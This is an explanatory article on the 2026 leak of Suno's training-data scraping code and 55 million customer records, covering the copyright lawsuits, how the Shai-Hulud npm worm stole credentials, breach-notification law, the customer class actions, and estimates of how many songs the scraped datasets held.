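# The July 2026 leak of Suno's training data

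## Suno and the dispute over its training data before the leak

Suno is an American company whose software turns a short written description into a finished song with vocals. On 15 July 2026, the news site 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* described source code that an intruder had taken from the company. Comments in the code name websites from which Suno gathered recordings and lyrics to train its models, including YouTube Music, the streaming service Deezer and the lyrics site Genius, and give amounts for several of them. Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026), an entry in a public register of stolen data, dates the breach to 25 November 2025, nearly eight months before the article. A Suno spokesperson said the company identified an incident that November, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked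 code reveals*. The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024, so the leak concerns how Suno collected music for its early products.

### The company

Mikey Shulman, Georg Kucsko, Martin Camacho and Keenan Freyberg founded Suno in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2022, according to a company profile by Contrary Research. All four had worked at Kensho, a financial-data AI company that S&P Global had bought. Shulman, the chief executive, told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that they had worked only with text there until a speech-recognition project for financial recordings got them hooked on audio. They first released Bark, a free model that reads text aloud. Many people advised them to stay with speech because it was the bigger market, but Bark's users kept trying to get it to make music.

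Suno opened a trial version of its music generator on the chat platform Discord in July 2023 and launched it publicly that December, when the company had ten staff. Microsoft built the tool into its Copilot assistant the same month. For Axios' *Gen AI music app Suno comes out of stealth* (2023), a reporter entered "a funky song about the craziness of AI hype" and got two 80-second tracks with different tunes and lyrics. Users could also write their own lyrics and specify only a style. The app rejected requests that named a musician, such as one for a Charlie Puth song about bananas.

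Later versions made longer songs, up to two minutes from March 2024 and up to four minutes from May 2024. A free account allows ten songs a day, for non-commercial use only. In a September 2026 court filing, Suno (2026) gave its subscription prices as $8 a month for 500 songs and $24 a month for 2,000.

Suno had more than 12 million users in August 2024, according to Shulman's *The Future of Music* (2024). By July 2026, over 100 million people had used it at least once, according to Lazarus's *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* (2026). Two million were paying subscribers, revenue was running at $300 million a year, and users were generating 7 million tracks a day. Suno raised $125 million in 2024, then $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion in November 2025, the month of the breach (Reuters, *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation*,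 2026). On 3 June 2026, six weeks before the leak, Shulman's *The Next Chapter for Suno* (2026) announced a further round of more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion.

That last price is eighteen times annual revenue, so it depends heavily on future growth and on the courts. Goldman (2026), in *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion*, questioned whether the audience is large enough and noted that the dispute over the training is far from settled. Antonio Rodriguez of Matrix Partners, a venture firm that backed Suno, called lawsuits from record labels "the risk we had to underwrite when we invested in the company". He added that he probably would not have invested if Suno had started out with label deals, because he thought it needed to build the product without such constraints. The labels later quoted both remarks against Suno in UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024).

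### How developers build a music generator

The constraints Rodriguez had in mind concern the recordings used to train a music generator. The generator runs on a model, a program whose behaviour is determined by billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than by rules a programmer wrote. Training sets the values of these parameters using existing recordings. The labels describe this process in four steps in UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), and Shulman's account of his own models on Latent Space matches their description reasonably well.

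1. The developer collects recordings in very large numbers, along with the text that goes with them, such as titles, genres and descriptions. The usual method is scraping, in which a program fetches material from websites automatically and in bulk.
2. The developer cleans the collection, throwing out duplicates, poor-quality files and anything else unwanted, and converts the rest to a common format.
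3. Software encodes the sound as numbers that a model can handle. A digital recording is already a string of numbers, but a very long one: at CD quality each second of a single channel takes 44,100 values, as the magazine Sound on Sound explains, so a three-minute song runs to almost eight million. Suno compresses this into a shorter sequence of tokens, each standing for a tiny stretch of sound. Shulman said that much of the company's "secret sauce" lies here and in the choice of data.
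4. The model trains on the tokens. It receives the opening of a recording and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this forecast with the token that really came next and shifts the parameters slightly, so that the right answer would have scored a little higher. Then it does the same again, an enormous number of times.

To make a new song, the finished model runs the fourth step without a recording to check against. It predicts a token, adds it to the sequence and predicts the next one. Chatbots produce text the same way, and Shulman said Suno had borrowed heavily from them.

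A model trained on sound alone could continue a tune, but it couldn't connect the words "sad country ballad" with a sound. For that it needs a wide range of recordings paired with descriptions, because it can't learn how drumming differs between country and hip-hop without plenty of examples of both. Good material of this kind was scarce, which Axios listed in 2023 as one reason convincing AI music had proved harder to make than text or images. Shulman also said that Suno trained on more than music, and suggested that other recordings of human voices could help with vocals, which were then a weak point. That may be why podcasts appear in the leaked code.

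All this gives a developer a strong reason to gather as much data as it can from as many sources as it can. Suno and the labels agree on that, but they disagree about what the model keeps. In its first answer to the labels' lawsuit, Suno (2024) described the model as a store of information about musical styles and denied that it is a library of recordings from which the software pastes together samples. The labels reply that a model can fit its training material too closely and then reproduce parts of it, which engineers call overfitting. Both accounts could be true, since a model can hold mostly general patterns and still reproduce a few passages nearly intact. In either case, the developer has to copy the recordings before training can start, and usually copies them again during cleaning and encoding.

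### Two copyrights in one song

If that copying needed permission, it might have to come from two owners, because a recorded song carries two separate copyrights in the United States. One covers the composition (the notes, chords and lyrics), and a music publisher usually owns or administers it. The other covers the sound recording, which is a particular performance of the song, and usually belongs to a record label. If two bands record the same song, there are three copyrights, one for the composition and one for each recording.

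Universal Music owns the copyright in Chuck Berry's recording of "Johnny B. Goode", but the rights in the composition apparently belong to two unrelated publishers, as Suno pointed out in 2024. A company that copies the audio file copies both the recording and the composition, while copying only the lyrics from a website involves only the composition.

The two rights also differ in strength. Under US law, the owner of a sound recording can stop others from duplicating the actual recorded sounds, but not from making a new recording that imitates them, however closely. This rule let Taylor Swift re-record her old albums when someone else owned the originals. Copyright in compositions has no such exception. A label therefore has little basis to sue over an AI track that sounds very much like one of its singers, unless the track contains pieces of the original audio. It has a stronger claim over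 the copying the developer did earlier to assemble the training data.

### The 2024 lawsuit and Suno's answer

That is the target the labels chose. On 24 June 2024 companies belonging to the three major groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts. They also sued its rival Udio in New York. The industry's trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America, managed both cases and announced them in RIAA's *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services Seek to Stop Unlicensed Use* (2024). The labels wanted a declaration that Suno had infringed their recordings, an order to stop, and damages. Their list of works ran to roughly 560 recordings. (Warner settled in November 2025; Universal and Sony carried on.)

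The labels had not seen Suno's training data. One of Suno's founders had described it on Discord in 2023 as a "mix of proprietary and public data", and when the labels wrote to Suno before suing, the company replied that the contents were "confidential business information". The labels therefore looked for evidence in Suno's output. They gave Suno the original lyrics of famous recordings, along with prompts describing each recording's decade, genre and type of singer. For Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" they collected 29 outputs in Berry's style, one of which repeated the rhythm of the chorus and the melodic shape of "go Johnny, go, go". They also got ten outputs resembling "Rock Around the Clock". The labels offered these outputs as evidence that Suno had copied the originals, but did not claim that the outputs themselves were infringing.

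The test is weak proof that Suno had used a particular recording. Suno answered that Spotify alone has hundreds of versions of "Johnny B. Goode", and that a model could have learned the tune from any of them. It also argued that the features the labels had picked out belong largely to the composition, which the labels don't own. The labels had also supplied the lyrics themselves, which probably narrowed the range of tunes Suno was likely to generate.

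The complaint also describes a Suno track that opened with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the prompt did not mention him. A tag is a short spoken or sung phrase that some producers use to mark their work. This example is harder to explain away because tags belong to recordings, and a cover version of a well-known tune would not account for one. Even so, the tag points only to some recording among the many he has worked on.

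Suno's answer, filed on 1 August 2024, largely removed the need to infer what it had trained on. The company wrote that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like", along with text descriptions available in the same way. It said the data contained tens of millions of recordings, that these "presumably included" recordings belonging to the labels, and that the case was not a "whodunnit". In a post the same day, Shulman argued that "learning is not infringing" and compared the model to a kid who learns to write rock songs by listening to rock.

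404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on 'Essentially All Music...'* reported that the RIAA called Suno's admission a major concession of facts the company had spent months trying to hide. It was a concession, but it hurt Suno's case less than the RIAA's wording suggests. Suno's main defence was fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, and a company that pleads fair use has little to gain from denying that it copied. The filing also did not confirm that any particular song was in the data.

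It also did not name any website. Music on "the open Internet" could come from YouTube, free archives, the preview pages of stock libraries or pirate sites, and who might have a complaint depends on which of these Suno used. Earlier in 2024, Bloomberg had asked Suno and Udio exactly what they had trained on, and neither would say, according to the report carried by Insurance Journal (2024). In September 2025 the labels accused Suno of taking its recordings from YouTube. Suno first admitted that source in its answer to the court in September 2026, seven weeks after the leak.

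It was also unclear how Suno had obtained the music. Suno said it had respected paywalls and passwords, but that does not explain how it would have obtained copies from a site like YouTube, which lets anyone play a song for free but does not provide an unrestricted copy to keep. Suno's 2024 answer gave only an overall figure, "tens of millions", without saying how much came from each source. Suno said the labels would have ample opportunity to examine the data in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence, but the public could not expect the same access. By June 2026, Goldman reported, Suno and Udio had both asked the courts to keep even the total size of their datasets confidential, arguing that competitors could use the figure to build rival products.

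## How Suno was broken into and what happened to customer data

In November 2025 someone using the name ellie.191 broke into Suno's systems and copied source code and customer records. The hacker later shared material with 404 Media, which published an article on 15 July 2026, and some of what Suno wanted to keep confidential became public. On 20 July Have I Been Pwned added 55,282,226 Suno accounts to its register. Suno had known of a break-in since November and had decided not to notify customers individually.

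### The Shai-Hulud worm

According to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* (2026), the hacker got in by infecting a Suno employee with Shai-Hulud, a worm that collected login credentials. A worm is malicious software that copies itself automatically from one victim to the next. Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the largest public registry of packages for the programming language JavaScript. A package is ready-made code that programmers install instead of writing their own. Packages depend on other packages, so a single web application can easily end up with hundreds of them, and its developers will never have read most of that code.

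When a developer installs an infected package, the hidden code runs on the developer's computer. It then looks for credentials, as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, explained in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). The main targets are access tokens for GitHub, a site where companies store their source code, and keys to cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Tokens and keys work like long passwords for programs, and developers often keep them on their machines so that their tools can log in automatically.

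The worm sends these credentials to the attacker and posts them on a public GitHub page. It then logs in to npm as the infected developer and inserts itself into other packages, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025). Anyone who installs the new version of one of these packages may be infected too. The attacker doesn't need to trick each of them, because they already trust the developer whose account the worm has taken over.

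Socket, a software security company, disclosed the first wave on 15 September 2025. It reached more than 500 packages, including some from the large security company CrowdStrike, according to CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). The attackers uploaded the first packages of a second wave between 21 and 23 November, and researchers reported it on 24 November, according to mnemonic's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 supply chain campaign rapidly spreading through npm packages and GitHub*. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 packages in this wave, with more than 20 million weekly downloads in total. They included packages from the software companies Zapier, PostHog and Postman. Different people may have run the two waves, according to the security firm Wiz, quoted in ITPro's *Shai-Hulud malware is back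 with a vengeance*.

The number of organisations the worm hit is less certain. mnemonic reported more than 25,000 GitHub repositories (project folders) filled with stolen data, but these belonged to only hundreds of users, so there were far fewer victims than repositories. Security Boulevard's *The Latest Shai-Hulud Malware is Faster and More Dangerous* (2025) reports that Wiz found some of the affected packages in roughly 27% of the cloud and code environments it examined. That figure measures how popular the packages were rather than how many companies were infected, because a company also had to install a poisoned version while it was in circulation.

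Have I Been Pwned dates the Suno breach to 25 November 2025, one day after public reports of the second wave, so the attacker more likely got in through that wave than the first. The first is still possible, because a token stolen in September keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it.

The hacker also may not have written the worm. Hicks (2025), in *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*, considered the public leakage of credentials the biggest risk of the second wave, since anyone who came across a stolen token could use it. ellie.191 may have spread the worm or just found credentials it had leaked. The claim that the worm was involved rests on the hacker's word. The timing fits well, but Suno confirmed in its statement only that there had been an incident in November.

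### From one employee's computer to the customer list

One employee's credentials can give access to much of a company's code and data. A GitHub token gives access to the private code its owner can read, within any limits the owner set when creating it. At a small, fast-growing company, that may be most of the code. A cloud key can give similar access to databases and stored files, where companies normally keep customer lists. Code and cloud storage often contain more keys, including ones for outside services such as Stripe, which processes Suno's card payments. It is not publicly known which of these routes led to the Stripe records.

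Tokens also bypass some of the usual defences. A person logging in to GitHub may have to enter a password and a code from a phone, but a program with a valid token doesn't need either. The intruder looks like one of the employee's own tools to the company's systems. The damage depends mostly on how much that employee could access and how quickly somebody notices the intrusion and cancels the credentials.

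Suno said that it identified the incident in November and contained it. If Have I Been Pwned has the right date for the breach, Suno would have noticed within five days. Containing a breach shuts the intruder out but doesn't remove copies already made. A list of 55 million email addresses takes up less than two gigabytes, so anyone with access to the database could have downloaded it in minutes.

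The hacker, ellie.191, denied having any particular aim, telling 404 Media, "I like to hack anything and everything" (Varvaris, 2026, *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users*). If that is true, ellie.191 did not set out to expose how Suno trained its models, and found the scraping code along with the customer records. The explanation does not account for why nearly eight months passed before the material came out.

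404 Media checked the customer data using a sample from the hacker. Some people in the sample confirmed that they had signed up to Suno with their phone numbers, and said the company had never told them about a breach. This is decent evidence that the records were real, but it couldn't show how many there were, and the first report's estimate turned out to be far too low.

### How much customer data the hacker took

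Suno gave its first account of the breach to 404 Media in July. Music Business Worldwide's *Five things to know about Suno’s data breach* reports that Suno gave a second account, worded slightly differently, after a customer sued it on 24 July. The table compares both accounts with the figures from the hacker and Have I Been Pwned.

| Account | People affected | Data involved |
|---|---|---|
| The hacker, reported by 404 Media on 15 July 2026 | "Hundreds of thousands" of customers | Email addresses or phone numbers, and Stripe payment information |
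| Suno's first statement, quoted by Engadget on 15 July | No figure | "No sensitive personal information"; no full card numbers |
| Have I Been Pwned, 20 July | 55,282,226 email addresses | Email addresses; phone numbers used to sign up; tens of thousands of Stripe records with names, physical addresses, purchase amounts, card types, expiry dates and last four digits |
| Suno's second statement, quoted by Music Business Worldwide | "Certain users" | "A limited amount of information"; no full card or bank account details |

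Have I Been Pwned's figure is roughly a hundred times the hacker's, most likely because 404 Media relied on the hacker's description and a sample, while Have I Been Pwned had a copy of the stolen dataset and could count the addresses. The larger figure is much more trustworthy. Have I Been Pwned verifies a dataset before listing it, according to CyberInsider's *Data breach at AI music service Suno exposed 55 million accounts*, although a listing is not an admission by the company. Suno's spokeswoman, Rachel Racusen, also did not dispute the number when the technology site TechCrunch reported it on 21 July.

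The number is a count of email addresses. It is close to the number of people, but someone with two accounts may be counted twice, and anyone who signed up with only a phone number is left out. The breach covered about half of the more than 100 million people who had tried Suno by mid-2026, and probably a larger share of those who had tried it by November 2025.

For most of these people the loss was fairly minor. The intruder did not get their passwords, according to Mozilla Monitor, a service that warns people when their data turns up in a breach. The summary above SecurityWeek's *Suno, Paidwork Data Breaches Affect Tens of Millions of Accounts* mentions passwords, but the article lists them only for Paidwork, an unrelated company. Troy Hunt, who founded the breach register Have I Been Pwned, said that 24% of the addresses had already appeared in earlier breaches, as reported in Teiss' *Suno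 data breach exposed personal information of more than 55 million users*. The remaining addresses, about 42 million, were new to the register.

The customers in the Stripe records are worse off, because each record links a name and home address to a purchase and the last four digits of a card. A fake message from Suno or a bank is much more convincing if it quotes the right digits and the right amount, although nobody can buy anything with those four digits alone. There are only tens of thousands of these records, so they cover at most a few per cent of the two million paying subscribers Suno had by mid-2026.

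Most of Suno's first statement is consistent with this. The company said it had no access to full card numbers, and the stolen records contain only partial ones. It said the incident "primarily" involved outdated source code, which does not rule out customer data. Its use of "sensitive" is harder to reconcile with the stolen records, though privacy lawyers often reserve the word for data such as health records and government identity numbers.

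The word "limited" in Suno's statement of 15 July may fairly describe the kinds of data involved, but it is a poor description of a breach that reached more than 55 million email addresses, and the statement gave customers no idea of that scale. Suno may not have known the scale either. It referred to the customer information "believed to be involved", which suggests that its November investigation had not settled exactly what the intruder had copied. The 55 million figure was public by the time of the second statement, but Suno still wrote of "certain users". It also said that it had hired an outside expert to audit its initial findings.

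### Whether Suno had to tell its users

Suno explained its silence by saying that individual notifications "were not warranted under applicable privacy laws". The forum user unglueclass23, who reposted part of the 404 Media article, concluded that email addresses, phone numbers and payment details apparently "don't matter enough to notify people". That is close to the legal position in much of the United States.

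In the United States, state law sets the rules for telling people about a breach at a privately owned company such as Suno, as Complete Music Update's *Two class action lawsuits filed over Suno's big data breach* (2026) explains. All 50 states have a breach notification law. According to guidance from the law firm Ropes & Gray quoted in the article, a company must generally notify people when someone gains unauthorised access to "certain categories" of their personal information. The duty to notify therefore depends on which categories each state lists. The customer's home state normally determines which law applies, so a company with users across the country has to check all of them.

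The list in Massachusetts, where Suno has its headquarters, covers only a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity number, or a financial account or payment card number. California's list is longer and includes medical and biometric data. California also requires notice when someone obtains an email address along with the password or security answer that opens an online account.

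An email address or phone number alone triggers neither law, so Suno's reading of them looks correct for the great majority of people in the dataset. If the intruder had also taken working passwords, the company would have had to write to its Californian users.

The Stripe records come closer to triggering a duty to notify because they pair names with card details. Some states explicitly exempt shortened numbers. Pennsylvania, for example, treats an account number cut to its last four digits as redacted, so the duty does not apply. The Massachusetts definition does not mention shortened numbers. The rule is meant to warn people whose cards a thief could use, and four digits are not enough for that, though a lawyer could argue that part of a card number is still card data. Suno's position in the United States is therefore defensible if the intruder took only the data types listed by Have I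 Been Pwned and no other state has a broader rule that applies.

European law is less comfortable for Suno. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protects any information about an identifiable person, and that includes an ordinary email address. It also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The United Kingdom has kept a very similar law. After a breach, a company can have two separate duties:

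- It must inform the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.
- It must inform the affected people themselves if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

Suno has a reasonable argument on the second duty, at least for users who had only an email address exposed. They can expect more spam and some phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to get money or passwords), which is unpleasant but arguably not a high risk. The argument is weaker for anyone in the Stripe records.

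The first duty is much harder to escape, because Suno would have to show that a stranger's possession of tens of millions of contact details, along with some home addresses and purchase histories, was unlikely to create any risk. In its statement, Suno discussed only individual notifications and did not mention whether it had informed any authority. If the dataset included European users and Suno did not inform an authority, it could be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. With revenue running at about $300 million a year, 2% would be about $6 million, so the €10 million limit would apply.

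In joint guidance, the EU's data protection authorities tell companies to reassess the risk as they learn more. Even if Suno's decision was reasonable in November, when it believed the leak was small, the company would have needed to reassess it on 20 July, when the count reached 55 million.

A company can also tell its users more than the law requires. The audio platform SoundCloud had a similar breach in December 2025, involving email addresses and profile data. It publicly confirmed the attack in the middle of that month and said that about 20% of its users were affected, or about 28 million people, according to TechRadar's *Confirmed*. Have I Been Pwned later counted 29.8 million accounts, close to SoundCloud's estimate. SoundCloud's users had a warning within weeks, though the comparison is a little unfair to Suno, because SoundCloud's attackers tried to extort money from it before releasing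 the data, which gave the company good reason to expect publicity anyway.

Complete Music Update wrote on 29 July that Suno had never formally alerted its users to the breach. When the security company Rescana (2026) searched again on 14 September, it found no incident notice on Suno's website, and Suno's account of the breach was still available only through the press.

### The customers' lawsuits

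Two customers sued Suno within two weeks of the 404 Media article. Alec Pilavian of Florida filed a proposed class action in the federal court in Massachusetts on 24 July, and Frank Rugnetta had filed another in Massachusetts by 29 July. In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same situation, here all the US users whose data the intruder took. A court must approve this before the case can proceed as a class action.

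According to Complete Music Update, the suits accuse Suno of negligence, breach of implied contract, breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, and unjust enrichment. Customers in such cases typically argue that the company made an unwritten promise to protect their data when it collected it, and then kept money it should have spent on security. None of these claims depends on the notification laws, so Suno could lose even if it is right that it had no duty to notify anyone.

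Pilavian accuses Suno of "cheap, ineffective security measures". He is seeking damages and a court order giving class members at least ten years of credit monitoring, Music Business Worldwide reported. One of the two complaints also alleges that this sort of attack was "a known risk" to Suno. The chronology partly supports this, because CISA had issued its alert about the first wave of Shai-Hulud on 23 September, two months before the breach. But if the second wave infected Suno's employee, the company had only about a day between the first public reports and the break-in. The worm had also infected packages published by CrowdStrike, a security company.

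So the infection alone reveals little about whether Suno was careless. If the hacker's account is right, one employee's credentials were enough to reach tens of millions of customer records. The plaintiffs would do better to ask why, and they could get an answer in discovery.

They will also have to show that the breach harmed them. One complaint describes a "certainly impending risk of fraud" that may last for the rest of users' lives. Federal courts require a concrete injury, and they have disagreed about when the risk of future fraud counts as one. The appeals court that covers Massachusetts took a fairly generous view in *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023). It let patients sue over a breach even though only one of the two named plaintiffs alleged that anyone had misused her data. But the thieves in that case stole names and Social Security numbers, which are enough to impersonate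 someone to a bank or a tax office.

Suno's users lost much less than that. A quarter of the email addresses had already leaked in earlier breaches, so many users would also struggle to prove that a phishing message resulted from this one. Credit monitoring is a poor fit for them too, because it detects new loans and accounts in a person's name, and an email address alone isn't enough to take out a loan. Customers in the Stripe records have the best case for damages, but they are comparatively few.

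Suno's delay may help the plaintiffs more, although they overstate it slightly. One complaint says users knew nothing for nine months, but the gap between 25 November and 15 July is a little under eight. Pilavian dates the public disclosure to 20 July, the date of the Have I Been Pwned entry rather than the first news report. By either date, customers had gone more than seven months without any particular reason to distrust an email that quoted their last Suno payment.

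## What the leaked files list, and how to read the numbers

Besides the customer records, ellie.191 gave 404 Media source code in which Suno's programmers had left comments about the music they were collecting. These notes can be very informative because programmers write them for colleagues rather than for courts or customers. But the computer ignores comments when it runs the code, so nobody has to correct one that is wrong or out of date.

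404 Media quoted comments from several files. One file, "youtube_music", recorded that Suno had collected "2,013,545 music clips" as of the file's last update. Another gave the size of nine datasets in hours. There was also a list of seven sources the code would pull material from, with a note that "non-music will be filtered out".

Other news outlets took these figures from 404 Media, so the numbers all depend on one newsroom's reading of the files. There is little reason to doubt that the files are real, since Suno itself said the intruder had mostly taken outdated source code. The marketing newsletter roo (2026) looked for a statement in which Suno disputed what the code shows about its scraping and found none.

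### The nine datasets

The table gives the hours that 404 Media reported. The total, the percentages, and all the averages and song counts below are calculated from those hours, not taken from the leaked files.

| Name in the code | Likely source | Hours | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | YouTube Music, probably recordings with descriptive labels | 152,162 | 39.9% |
| youtube_music | YouTube Music, Google's music streaming service | 113,879 | 29.8% |
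| pond5_music | Pond5, a stock library that sells licences for background music | 62,117 | 16.3% |
| imslp | International Music Score Library Project, a free online library of mostly classical scores that also offers recordings | 19,514 | 5.1% |
| genius_hq | Genius, a lyrics site | 17,615 | 4.6% |
| deezer | Deezer, a subscription streaming service | 12,287 | 3.2% |
| jamendo | Jamendo, a Luxembourg platform that licenses music | 3,726 | 1.0% |
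| free sound | Freesound, a site where people share recorded sounds | 410 | 0.1% |
| musescore_lyrics | MuseScore, a site for sheet music | 103 | under 0.1% |
| **Total** | | **381,813** | **100%** |

The total is about 43.6 years of continuous play, the same figure roo reached. About 70% of it is in the two sets with YouTube names. Pond5 is a distant second, and Deezer, which appeared in many of the headlines, accounts for about 3%.

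Hours are a sensible unit for a developer because an hour of audio produces roughly the same number of tokens whether it contains one symphony or twenty short pop songs. A musician or a record label would rather know how many recordings Suno copied and which ones.

Most of the names are easy to match to a website, but a few need interpretation. "Ytm" is almost certainly short for YouTube Music, and "tagged" suggests each recording came with labels such as genre or mood. Suno would have wanted a large set like that to teach its model to follow written prompts.

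The files also list 17,615 hours of audio under Genius. Genius publishes lyrics and does not host songs itself, as Music Business Worldwide noted, although Apple Music subscribers can play tracks through its pages. The audio must therefore have come from some other service. Suno may have captured it from the Apple player, or taken lyrics from Genius and matched them with recordings from somewhere else, such as YouTube. Matching would make sense because a model learning to sing needs to connect written words with how they sound when sung. If all of that audio came from YouTube, YouTube's share of the list would rise from 70% to about 74%.

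Freesound and the score library differ from Pond5 and Jamendo, although 404 Media grouped all four as stock music libraries. Much of Freesound is sounds like rain, footsteps and single drum hits, while the score library mainly offers works whose composers died long ago. The copyright in those compositions has usually expired, but a modern recording of a Beethoven sonata can still have its own copyright, so the age of the music doesn't determine whether Suno was free to copy the audio.

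### From hours to songs

YouTube Music is the only source with both a number of hours and a number of clips, so we can estimate the average length of its recordings but not those of other sources. Dividing the 113,879 hours in youtube_music by its 2,013,545 clips gives an average of about 3 minutes 24 seconds per clip.

That is the length of an ordinary pop song, which suggests that Suno saved whole songs from YouTube Music, even though the programmers called them "clips".

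The calculation only works if the clip count and the hours describe the same collection at the same time, and they come from different files. If Suno's programmers recorded the clip count first, and the collection had doubled by the time they recorded the hours, the true average would be only 1 minute 42 seconds. The list of seven sources omits Pond5 and MuseScore, which both appear in the list of hours. This is some evidence that the files date from different times or served different purposes.

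Still, the average is close to the length of a typical song, which is a reason to think that the two numbers belong together. Two unrelated counts could have given an average of forty seconds or fifteen minutes. If the clip count instead covered both YouTube sets, the average would be almost eight minutes, which is too long for a collection of mostly popular songs.

At 3 minutes 24 seconds per song, the ytm_tagged set would hold about 2.7 million songs, bringing the total for the two YouTube sets to 4.7 million. All nine datasets together would hold about 6.75 million. By July 2026, Suno's users were generating slightly more tracks than that every day. These song counts are only approximations, since a symphony movement can run for fifteen minutes and a sound effect for two seconds.

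Estimating track counts from the length of a pop song is least reliable for stock music, because much of it is written for advertisements and short videos. Pond5 says it holds 2.5 million music tracks, and according to Music Business Worldwide, 404 Media concluded that Suno had taken a substantial portion of them. At pop-song length, the 62,117 hours listed for Pond5 would be about 1.1 million tracks, or 44% of the library. If the tracks averaged 89 seconds, the same hours would cover all 2.5 million. Pond5's library was probably smaller in 2023 and 2024 than it is now, which would make Suno's share larger. 404 Media's conclusion therefore holds up under a wide range of assumptions.

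### How much came from Deezer

Several headlines gave the impression that Suno had also taken millions of songs from Deezer. MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries* and Mixmag's *AI music generator Suno scraped “millions of songs” from YouTube and Deezer* both give a single number for several sites, which readers could easily take to mean millions from each. TechRadar's *Suno trained its AI on millions of songs from YouTube Music* did much the same, though its text correctly gives the Deezer material in hours. The headlines are probably true of all the sites combined.

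404 Media reported no count of Deezer tracks, only the 12,287 hours. How many recordings that represents depends on whether Suno had whole songs or excerpts:

- If they were whole songs of the same average length as the YouTube clips, there were about 217,000.
- If they were 30-second previews, there were about 1.5 million.

Neither estimate amounts to "millions". Suno would have had to keep an average of 22 seconds of each recording to fit even two million of them into 12,287 hours.

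The 30-second figure comes from Deezer's limits on people who don't pay. Its rules for developers, which cover apps that other companies build on its service, allow only a 30-second extract of any song a listener picks. This applies even to listeners with a free account, because full songs require a paid subscription. However, Deezer's mixes, which work like radio stations, can play full tracks to anyone through a player embedded in a web page, though the listener can't choose the songs.

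Deezer also tells developers that, for legal reasons, it can't supply the audio file directly through its API, which other companies' programs use to request data. A program could get 30-second extracts quite easily, but to get whole songs, Suno would have needed a subscription, a way of recording the mixes, or some way around Deezer's restrictions. These rules for outside apps don't show what people could hear for free in Deezer's own app, and they may have been different in 2023.

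Suno's own statements suggest that it collected excerpts. It told the court in 2024 that it had respected paywalls and passwords. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)*, a notice for consumers in California, says that the company does not create logins to get training data from sites that require them. That notice covers Suno's speech models, such as Bark, rather than its music generator. But if Suno followed the same practice for music, it would have had little from Deezer except previews.

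Previews would also have been useful. Suno's first public product made tracks of about 80 seconds, and half a minute of a song is enough to learn what a voice or an instrument sounds like. Learning how a song develops from first verse to last chorus takes longer recordings, but Suno had plenty of those from YouTube. So the Deezer figure could plausibly mean 1.5 million excerpts, and perhaps that is the more likely reading. This is still a guess, because 404 Media could not tell from the files exactly how Suno had scraped the platforms other than YouTube.

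If Suno had 217,000 whole songs, it would have to explain how it got them without getting past a paywall. With 1.5 million excerpts, it would have a better explanation, but it would have copied part of nearly seven times as many recordings, and more artists and labels would have reason to complain.

The same uncertainty affects Genius and Pond5. The Genius hours would come to about 311,000 whole songs or 2.1 million 30-second excerpts. Pond5 charges for its tracks, but stock libraries normally let customers listen before they buy, often with a spoken watermark over the music. It is unclear how much of a track either site played for free in 2023 and 2024, so the 30-second preview length is an assumption for Genius, as it would be for Pond5.

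### Duplicates and discarded recordings

The total of 381,813 hours counts a recording twice if it appears in two datasets. The biggest risk of double counting is between the two YouTube sets, because Suno could have made one by labeling songs from the other. If ytm_tagged included everything in youtube_music, the list would contain 267,934 hours of distinct audio, or about 30.6 years. YouTube's share would fall to 57%, and the list would total about 4.7 million songs. A hit song could also easily be in the YouTube, Deezer and Genius sets at once.

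Suno did not necessarily train a model on everything it collected. The note about filtering out non-music shows that the programmers expected to discard some of the material, and it is unclear whether they counted the hours before or after doing so. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, which covers its music models, describes a similar step of removing "junk or other low-quality data" before training. The filtering makes little difference to a copyright claim over the downloading itself, because Suno had already made a copy by then, but it matters much more to anyone who wants to know whether a particular song influenced what Suno generates.

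The nine figures also can't show how the collection grew. Each one gives a dataset's size when a programmer last wrote it down, at some point in 2023 or 2024. Suno may have kept adding to some of these datasets for months afterwards and deleted others.

### The missing recordings

A bigger problem is that the list seems to cover only part of what Suno had. If each recording were the length of a pop song, the nine datasets would contain fewer than 7 million recordings, even counting duplicates. Suno admitted to "tens of millions" in August 2024.

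Short excerpts can't easily explain that gap. If all the Deezer and Genius audio consisted of 30-second previews, the total would rise to about 9.8 million recordings. To reach 20 million, the least that "tens of millions" can reasonably mean, the recordings on the list would have to average 69 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the YouTube Music figures. At the length of a pop song, 20 million recordings would last about 1.13 million hours, three times the total for the whole list.

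Suno most likely had other datasets that these comments do not cover, or collected much more before August 2024. 404 Media wrote only that the code gives details about "at least some of the scraping". Other parts of the code concern podcasts and a cappella versions of songs, which do not have their own entries among the nine. Suno may also have counted differently in court, for example by treating several pieces of one song as separate files.

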